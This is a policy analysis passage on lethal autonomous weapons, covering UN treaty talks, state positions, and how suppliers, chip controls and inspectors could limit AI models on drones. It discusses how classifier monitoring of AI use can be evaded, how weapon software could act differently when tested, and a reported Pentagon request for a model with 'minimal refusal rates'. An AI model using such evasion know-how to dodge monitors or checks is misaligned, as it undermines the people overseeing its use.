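Setting the target profile does not count as picking a target. The chair read out this interpretation hours before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. If the crew names a category and the weapon selects which objects within it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. The crew can instead choose a "specific group of targets", such as a formation the crew has identified, so sending the drone after one convoy that scouts had photographed would probably fall outside the description.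 The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction and has the same weakness if the convoy scatters.

The UN text differs from the American directive on intended use. Under the directive, the Pentagon can class a drone as semi-autonomous if it intends to use the drone only that way. The chair said that paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, and that the group considered but did not adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A quadcopter whose software can search an area could therefore count as autonomous even when a pilot marks every target. A software update could also bring a whole fleet within the description without visibly changing the aircraft.

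The words about loss of life came out of a long dispute over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. An earlier draft dealt with this by covering any system that could kill, even if it could also be used only to damage objects. The chair interprets the final version similarly. Under this interpretation, an attack drone would still fit the description if the lorry it hit was empty. It is less clear whether the description covers an interceptor built only to ram uncrewed aircraft.

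Paragraph 25 applies wherever the recognition model runs. If a server chose the tanker and radioed steering commands to the drone, the two together would still be a combination that selects and attacks a target. The previous December's draft, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated combination", which suggests parts that need each other to work. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts the chair's assurance that the new wording means the same thing. In a network, the sensor that finds the target may change from one day to the next. Sari warns that a sensor that is not itself a weapon might need a legal weapons review merely because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon.

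SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that an earlier rolling text would not cover decision-support systems, which only recommend targets, even though some people think they raise the same concerns. The adopted wording probably excludes them too, including systems like Lavender, as long as a person approves each attack, even after only a glance.

### Effects that cannot be anticipated and limited

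The July draft of the report prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) singled out this prohibition, in paragraph 32, as one that had to stay in the text. On the last day, Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among the paragraphs that used "must" to express obligations.

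The tanker drone's effects are limited because it carries one warhead, has to stay above a ten-kilometre stretch of road, and will run out of battery. Whether the commander can anticipate those effects depends on how precise the forecast has to be. The commander knows that the drone will probably hit a tanker somewhere on that road, but not whose tanker or who will be standing beside it. A state that uses such drones will say that this knowledge is enough, at least on roads that only the army uses. That argument is much weaker on a road that civilian tankers also use.

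Jamming prevents the supervisor from calling off the attack, but a boundary or time limit stored on board still applies. If a commander relies on the supervisor to keep the attack's effects lawful, the drone becomes unlawful to use as soon as nobody can reach it, and the commander should foresee this wherever jamming is likely.

The prohibition adds little to existing law, which already bans indiscriminate attacks. Its practical value would be to make armies ask before launch which of a weapon's limits depend on a radio link.

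### Human control after the link is gone

The adopted elements require control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law, and they specify how people exercise that control, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting. The ICRC valued the practical measures that the July draft attached to this requirement and asked states not to weaken them.

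Türkiye recorded a narrower interpretation before joining the consensus. It said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that paragraph 36(d) allows for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

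Those two examples are mild, since hardly anyone objects to a drone flying itself home, but the word "including" leaves room for others. On Türkiye's reading, the tanker drone could go on to attack after losing its link, because a commander had authorised the road, the time limit and the target profile. Austria accepted the same report and told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. A drone that nobody can reach isn't under human control in any ordinary sense.

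Türkiye's statement doesn't bind anyone else. No delegation objected when the chair invited others to speak, but they were about to break up for the final round of bargaining, so their silence is little evidence of agreement. The statement does show that the group reached consensus without settling the main question about jammed drones. Russia would leave states even more room, calling human control important and wanting each state to decide what form it takes.

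### Predictability, testing and responsibility

The July draft called for tests in realistic and variable surroundings and required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Realistic tests of the tanker drone would have to include jamming, dusk, wet roads and civilian lorries. The draft sets no performance threshold, so each army would decide for itself what is adequate. A detector that works well over water but badly in towns might be adequate for one mission and useless for another.

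In the last week of bargaining, the text changed from requiring that people understand a system to requiring only that it *can* be understood. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records the chair explaining that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a system. By the chair's account, the requirement in the adopted version applies to the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army could meet it with a good manual and honest test results, even if the officer who launches the tanker drone had never opened either. Training would have to close that gap, as the Patriot accidents showed.

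The same draft used terms such as predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which some delegations did not accept as agreed terms of IHL. Traceability would matter greatly to investigators when a drone strikes without a communications link. They could examine its record of which object it selected and with what score, if it kept one and the record survived the explosion.

The elements end with measures on responsibility and accountability. Armenia welcomed the draft's reference to a responsible human chain of command. For the tanker drone, that chain would lead to the commander who ordered the launch and to whoever approved the target profile. It would not settle what state of mind a court should require if the drone killed a civilian driver, and prosecutions are likely to fail on that question.

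Even these modest duties may not apply equally to all states. Türkiye said that "must" in the report only restates duties each state already has. Türkiye isn't a party to the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons, so it doesn't accept that the report obliges it to carry them out. It also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data.

### What the negotiators took out

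The largest deletion in the last week was paragraph 34 of the July draft, a prohibition that Austria said dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. Some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language. The chair thought "should" would weaken states' existing duties, so he removed the whole paragraph and suggested that it might return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

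Even the July draft lacked two other limits, which the ICRC asked states to add in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Earlier rolling texts contained this restriction, but the negotiators dropped it.

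The ICRC explains the second limit with the example of a bus. A civilian bus is a military objective while an army uses it to carry soldiers. Unlike a tank, it can return to civilian use, and it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes.

The two proposals would treat the weapons in this table very differently. "Allowed" means only that the proposal itself would not forbid the use.

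| Weapon | Ban on targeting people | Only objects military by nature |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter searching a wood for tanks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone searching a road for ordinary fuel tankers | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Molniya choosing among the propane tanks at a petrol station | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Bakhmut quadcopters sent to attack anything they found | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The ICRC argues for protecting people mainly because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons could be used without a serious risk of violating IHL. It also expects anti-personnel versions to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, and a machine that fires at a human shape can't determine whether it is.

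Both proposals would restrict capabilities that armies value, which probably explains the resistance. Much of the fighting in Ukraine is against infantry, and the most successful recent drone campaign there is against lorries and fuel. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would rule out onboard target selection in that campaign, though not last-mile guidance towards a lorry that a person has marked. An army without working satellite links, such as Russia's, would therefore lose more than an army that has them.

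Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and the risk that they end up in the wrong hands, but the revised draft didn't.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the group's report did not reflect all its progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The ICRC had said much the same about the July draft. Supporters of a treaty accepted a thin text because they expected to strengthen it once negotiations began.

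### The November conference

States had the chance to begin negotiations at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia disrupted the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers.

On the last day, the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties decided instead that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that the group will do this in 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

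Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". That claim has some merit, because the new mandate is for a full instrument rather than elements of one. States can draft a complete text without calling it a negotiation, and if they agree on every line, turning it into a protocol would be fairly quick.

But opponents can still stop it at several points. The group needs consensus on the text, and the parties need consensus again to adopt it as a protocol. The protocol would then enter into force only after 20 states accepted it, and it would bind only the states that did. Russia could let the others finish a protocol in 2028 and not join. Løvold also points out that the mandate leaves the instrument's content open, so the group may have to argue again over much of what it agreed in September.

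### Where the main states stand

Russia and the United States opposed a negotiating mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, which fits its national policy of allowing autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and sees no convincing case for additional limits. It told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. Russia also has the clearest record of any state of using such weapons, so a new rule could restrict it immediately.

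China has been less obstructive and less specific. In September it welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. A 2022 Chinese working paper distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It listed several marks of an unacceptable weapon, including indiscriminate effects and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. The jammed tanker drone would have the second mark. But China seems to consider a weapon unacceptable only if it has all the marks, including an ability to learn beyond what people expected, and hardly any real drone would have them all.

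European states are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for a binding protocol, alongside Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria warned in September that another mandate just to deliberate would solve nothing. Switzerland wants a two-tier approach that bans some systems and regulates the rest, and called the draft of 3 September the minimum it could accept. France thought the draft contained the core of what was needed and could be refined later. Britain praised the CCW and asked for a mandate with broad support, but did not commit to a treaty. Of these states, Türkiye was the most opposed, saying that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument.

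By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Jurist more cautiously describes these states as supporting negotiations on one or being open to them. A state that is open to negotiations may not sign the resulting instrument.

The ICRC has no vote, but states take its views on the laws of war seriously. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued halfway through the conference, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Afterwards, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. In 2023, its president and the UN Secretary-General had jointly called for a treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August, when that deadline could no longer be met.

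### Should the talks leave the CCW?

The UN General Assembly offers a way round the consensus rule, because it decides by vote. In November 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution asked the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", but did not open separate talks (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Many of the 156 may have voted for it because it kept the work in Geneva, so the count may overstate support for moving the talks out of the CCW.

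People who want to leave argue that the consensus rule rewards obstruction. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, an article written after the 2023 mandate, blames a small group of highly militarised states for diluting reports and blocking progress. Events of the last two years support the complaint. Opponents got the manufacturing paragraph deleted in September and the word "negotiate" removed in November, both times without needing to persuade a majority.

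States have negotiated weapons treaties outside consensus-based forums before. When the CCW could not agree to ban anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments negotiated a separate treaty and finished it in 1997. Another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly launched the talks that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. All three treaties are stricter than anything states could have agreed by consensus.

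The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty could face similar pressure to withdraw if their drones had to turn back when jammed while a neighbour's kept attacking.

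Russia, which has a veto in the CCW, unsurprisingly says that discussing the subject anywhere else would be counterproductive. Britain makes a better case for staying, which is that the CCW brings together governments with the military and technical knowledge to write rules that armies can follow. The September text has gaps, but both Russia and Austria have agreed to it.

A treaty without the main military powers would not stop Russia from launching another V2U, but it could commit its members not to buy weapons that search for and attack people, and give them a common standard to press on allies and suppliers. The landmine treaty is some evidence for this, since the United States did not join it but used very few anti-personnel mines for decades afterward. This effect is slow, however, and armies are already buying drones.

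States that want a treaty could keep working on the CCW instrument until 2028 while gathering votes for a General Assembly mandate in case the instrument fails. This would put some pressure on the states that prefer the CCW, because blocking the text there would no longer end the effort to get a treaty. It would also require the 98 governments to find out which of them would sign a treaty that Russia and the United States had rejected.

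## Can limits be enforced once the model runs on the weapon?

An armed force can enforce limits on the models in its own weapons, but outsiders have few ways to make it do so. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut them off. It can do neither once a copy is on a drone that flies without a communications link. Export controls can make the drone's computer more expensive and harder to buy in bulk, but they can't keep a cheap part with many civilian uses away from a determined army. Inspection is also difficult because one software setting may be the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that attacks without it.

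### Who can observe, change or withdraw a model?

A model in a company's data centre is fairly easy to supervise. Every request passes through the company's computers, so the company can record it, block it, replace the model or close the account. A model on a drone is a file on a memory chip, and an army may have thousands of copies that each work without contacting anyone.

Military clouds fall between these two, and the supplier's powers there vary widely. National security users get Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model for them, through Anthropic's partner companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov. A monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.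 Anthropic's usage rules for the Pentagon were therefore "a purely contractual limit".

| Where the model runs | Who can observe its use? | Who can change it? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | The company | The company | The company |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deployment, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI's monitoring software and cleared staff | OpenAI | OpenAI, by ending the contract after a breach |
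| Claude Gov | The military | The military and its cloud suppliers, using versions from Anthropic | The military; Anthropic can only stop supplying it |
| A drone without a link | Nobody during the flight | The army or its supplier, between flights | The army, by removing it from every drone |

Withdrawing a model can be slow even when it runs in a data centre. When the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products in March 2026, it gave them up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A company that ends a drone contract has even less effect at first, because the copies it has already delivered keep working. It can stop sending updates, which will gradually make the model worse at recognising vehicles as camouflage changes.

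### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) rules out using them for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. It also limits the deployment to the cloud, excluding edge devices because "there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons" on them.

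Under this restriction, the Pentagon gets no copy of the model to load onto a drone, so no weapon can keep using the model after losing its link. OpenAI also keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, the software around the model that screens its use. The stack includes classifiers (smaller models that check for forbidden uses), which OpenAI can update as it learns what to look for. Some OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government on the deployment.

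The contract wording OpenAI published is narrower than the company's summary of it. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may prohibit little that the directive allows. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, contrasts this with Anthropic's position of banning the use whether or not it was lawful.

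OpenAI says the contract ties the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was agreed, so a looser version of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons would not relax the contract's limits. That protection is useful now that the Pentagon has to rewrite the directive, but the 2023 version already permits autonomous weapons.

### What a cloud-only rule misses

OpenAI argues that its cloud deployment can't power a fully autonomous weapon because such a weapon would need a model on board, but this is true only of a weapon without a data link. A drone with a good satellite connection could send pictures to a data centre and receive a target in return. The language models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds to issue a command, which is too slow for steering but fast enough for choosing a parked lorry to strike.

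A cloud model can also finish its work before take-off. Suppose it reads a night's reconnaissance reports and lists the coordinates of 40 likely fuel depots. An officer approves the list in ten minutes, or 15 seconds per depot. The next morning, 40 drones fly to those coordinates with no communications link and no OpenAI software on board. This complies with the cloud-only rule, and a person is recorded as having approved every target.

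Glover reports a similar objection from an unnamed source, who told The Verge that large algorithms in the cloud, rather than on the device, do much of the identification, tracking and analysis for an autonomous weapon. That is wrong for the V2U, which does its recognition on board, but it fairly describes headquarters software such as Maven.

Classifiers can catch this kind of misuse only if it is visible in the requests and answers. A request for a list of fuel depots looks the same whether an analyst will spend an hour checking each one or a program will forward the coordinates straight to the drones. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have to know what happens after the answer leaves its system.

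A more basic objection is that an army can build small recognition models without a frontier company. The V2U runs a detector from the YOLO family, whose basic versions anyone can download, and the SCOUT researchers trained their detector on about 3,500 pictures. Free civilian detectors did badly on military vehicles in Liezenga and colleagues' tests, so an army needs its own pictures. An army at war can get them because it films enemy vehicles every day. Russia could still fly the AI-guided Molniya if every frontier company refused all weapons work.

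OpenAI has also had a small connection to drones outside the cloud agreement. Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two companies in a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Its technology would turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and have no role in flying the drones or choosing targets. According to The Decoder, defence officials wanted the same limit on generative AI generally.

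StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* adds that OpenAI would supply only an open-source model. A customer can run such a model on its own computers, where OpenAI can't monitor or recall it. It would then be up to the customer to limit the model to translating orders rather than choosing targets.

### Have OpenAI's terms changed?

OpenAI amended the agreement on 2 March, after public criticism. The new wording bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. The published additions did not change the weapons clause.

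On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, for work on classified networks (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)). Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked whether OpenAI's May terms were the same as its February terms.

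OpenAI published principles for all its national security work on 8 July. The accompanying post, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), repeats the ban on directing autonomous weapons and calls it consistent with the principles. The principles are less restrictive. Under them, appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints.

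A quadcopter that searches a wood for tanks within a boundary and a time limit could fit that description. The principles promise closer scrutiny of targeting systems, and the contract may be stricter, but neither July document mentions the cloud-only rule. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the ban on directing autonomous weapons was still in place, but it also didn't say where the models may run. These omissions don't show that OpenAI has dropped the rule, since the principles cover many customers and are less detailed than a contract.

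Outsiders can't settle the matter by reading the contract. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. One document includes a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a task.

OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether the signed contract includes the clause matters because OpenAI presents refusals as one of its safeguards. Its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, argued in March that technical controls are often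 more reliable than contract clauses. A promise to refuse as little as possible would weaken those controls.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. It had agreed to give up most of its other restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

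The Pentagon insisted on the right to "all lawful uses". Its spokesman said in February that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative policy institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more practical version of this argument, that the military can't be sure what it will be able to do if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on.

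Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that the company was a supply-chain risk. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the law on supply-chain risks. It added that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

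The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. It also considered the secretary responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree.

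The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that insists on limits. They don't decide whether the Pentagon may build autonomous weapons or whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

The more easily a supplier can watch a model and switch it off, the better it can enforce its limits, but the more reason a commander has to fear losing the model in the middle of an operation. No court can remove this conflict. The government's original case relied on the claim that Anthropic had hidden access to its deployed models. By the time of the California ruling, nobody disputed that it had no such access. Without it, Anthropic was harder to portray as a possible saboteur, but it also could not have stopped the Pentagon from breaking the rules it was fighting to keep.

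### Can chip controls keep models off weapons?

If suppliers can't control the model, governments might try to control the computer that runs it. Ukrainian specialists have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules in the V2U and the AI-guided Molniya, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in the Molniya were Jetson Orins. Semafor reports that Nvidia doesn't sell the part in Russia but that resellers offer it.

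American controls on AI chips mainly target data-centre processors, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and which frontier companies buy by the thousand. A drone needs only one small module, and Nvidia priced its cheapest Orin developer kit at $249 in December 2024. Farm-robot makers and university laboratories buy the same boards. Western governments have separately banned exports of most advanced electronics to Russia since 2022, so a Russian buyer has to go through a middleman in another country.

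The extra cost of smuggling is small for an army. Suppose it quadruples the price of a module to about $1,000. Launching six drones a day for a month would take about 180 modules, which would cost about $180,000, less than two American Switchblades.

Controls are more likely to work against large orders. Fitting a module to each of the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2s reportedly launched in September 2025 would cost $2.2 million at the smuggled price. Russia could afford that, but a little-known trading company that orders thousands of modules a month is easier to notice than one that orders a few dozen. Nvidia and its distributors could ask such buyers to name their final customers. Investigators could also use serial numbers to trace captured modules to the distributor that sold them, then cut off the reseller. A new reseller might take over within weeks, so controls would probably reduce and delay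 deliveries rather than stop them.

Chip controls could also make some autonomous weapons less accurate without making them rarer. A designer who can't get an Orin can shrink the detector to fit a weaker chip, but the compression tests on YOLO models suggest that it would then find fewer small objects. An army that cares little about mistakes might launch the drone anyway.

### A setting that inspectors can't see

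Nuclear arms inspectors have usually counted things such as missiles and launchers, which are large and take time to build or convert. A single line in a settings file may determine whether a drone waits for approval or attacks when it finds a target. The drone looks the same either way, and a crew could change the line in seconds. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal that armed forces set rules for a piece of hardware and then keep the hardware for years. They did not plan for an update a week later that greatly expands what it can do.

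Hardware sometimes settles part of the question, since nobody can approve a target after launch if the drone has no radio. But a radio shows only that someone could have approved the attack.

Inspectors could check software without reading it by using a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character in the file produces a different code. A testing centre could record the hash of an approved version, and an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the software on a drone in the field. Governments would not have to hand over source code, an obligation Türkiye has already rejected. However, the setting that matters may be in a separate mission file that changes with every flight. A government could also hide other drones from the inspector.

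An inspector could also test the drone on a range by having a crew send it towards a dummy tank, cut the link and see whether it attacks. The result would apply only to that drone with that day's settings. Software can also behave differently during a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were on a test stand and reduced their emissions only then, and regulators took years to discover it.

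These checks are most useful to an army verifying that its own units follow its rules, because it can inspect any drone at any time and punish a crew that lies. Rival states can do neither, and although a treaty could give them some access, they would still have to trust that nobody changed the setting after the inspectors left.

### What would investigators have after the strike?

If a drone searching a road for fuel tankers loses its data link, carries on and explodes beside a civilian lorry, investigators trying to establish who was at fault need to know what the crew told it to do, what its model detected and whether anyone approved the target. Small Wars Journal warns that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator log or video, which makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny.

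The drone could keep its own log of detections, scores, link status and commands. If the log recorded 100 detections of 100 bytes each and one 50-kilobyte picture every second, a 90-minute flight would take up about 320 megabytes, which fits on any modern memory card. Getting the card back would be difficult because an attack drone carries its recorder right next to the explosive. An airliner's crash-proof recorder weighs several kilograms, as much as a small drone's warhead.

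A log that does survive needs protection against editing. The software can give each entry a code that also depends on the entry before it:

code for this entry = hash(this entry + code for the previous entry)

If someone changes or deletes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. The army could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate every code, unless it had already given one of the later codes to somebody outside the unit.

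The same method works better for a record made before launch, because that record stays on the ground and survives the explosion. The crew's computer could save the mission file, with the target profile, boundary, time limit, software version and instructions for a lost link, and send its hash to a military inspector. Anyone who intercepted the hash would learn nothing about the mission. After a disputed strike, the inspector could check that the file the unit produced was the one it had registered.

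| Evidence | After a jammed drone returns or lands intact | After the drone explodes | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard log | What the model detected, when the link failed and whether an approval arrived | Usually nothing | Whether a detection was right, unless the log includes pictures |
| Launch record | What the crew authorised | The same | What the drone did |
| Test records | How often the model had failed in similar conditions | The same | Why this strike went wrong |
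| Inspection of procedures | How the unit normally sets up its drones | The same | Whether this crew followed the procedure |
| Wreckage | Which parts it carried and perhaps its software | Fragments, which may show whether it had a radio | Whether a person chose the target before launch |

Test records are most useful for showing what people knew. If the developers had found that the model often labelled milk tankers as fuel tankers in rain, and the commander had read their report, launching on a wet day would be hard to excuse. If nobody had tested the model in rain, that would suggest a failure by whoever approved the weapon. Inspectors can check whether such warnings reach the crews, for example by asking several operators what their drones do after losing the link.

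Wreckage is often the only evidence the attacked side can examine without the attacker's help, and encryption can make it less useful. Ukrainian specialists could read the code from the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia because its module was unencrypted. Most armies would want to encrypt theirs so that an enemy who finds an unexploded drone can't study the model. But encryption would also lock out war-crimes investigators unless the army gave them the key.

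The evidence is therefore usually split between the attacked side, which has the wreckage, and the attacking side, which has the launch record, the test records and the crew. A cloud system's logs at least survive the attack, and OpenAI lists audit logs among the extra safeguards a high-risk deployment may need. But those logs would cover only the cloud model's advice, and the government could still keep them secret.

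National law could give armies a reason to preserve the evidence they hold. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would have required records of how a weapon selected its targets. A stricter rule could forbid launching an autonomous weapon without a registered mission file and make a missing file an offence in itself. Prosecutors would then not have to reconstruct a drone's last minutes to convict a commander who kept no record of its instructions.
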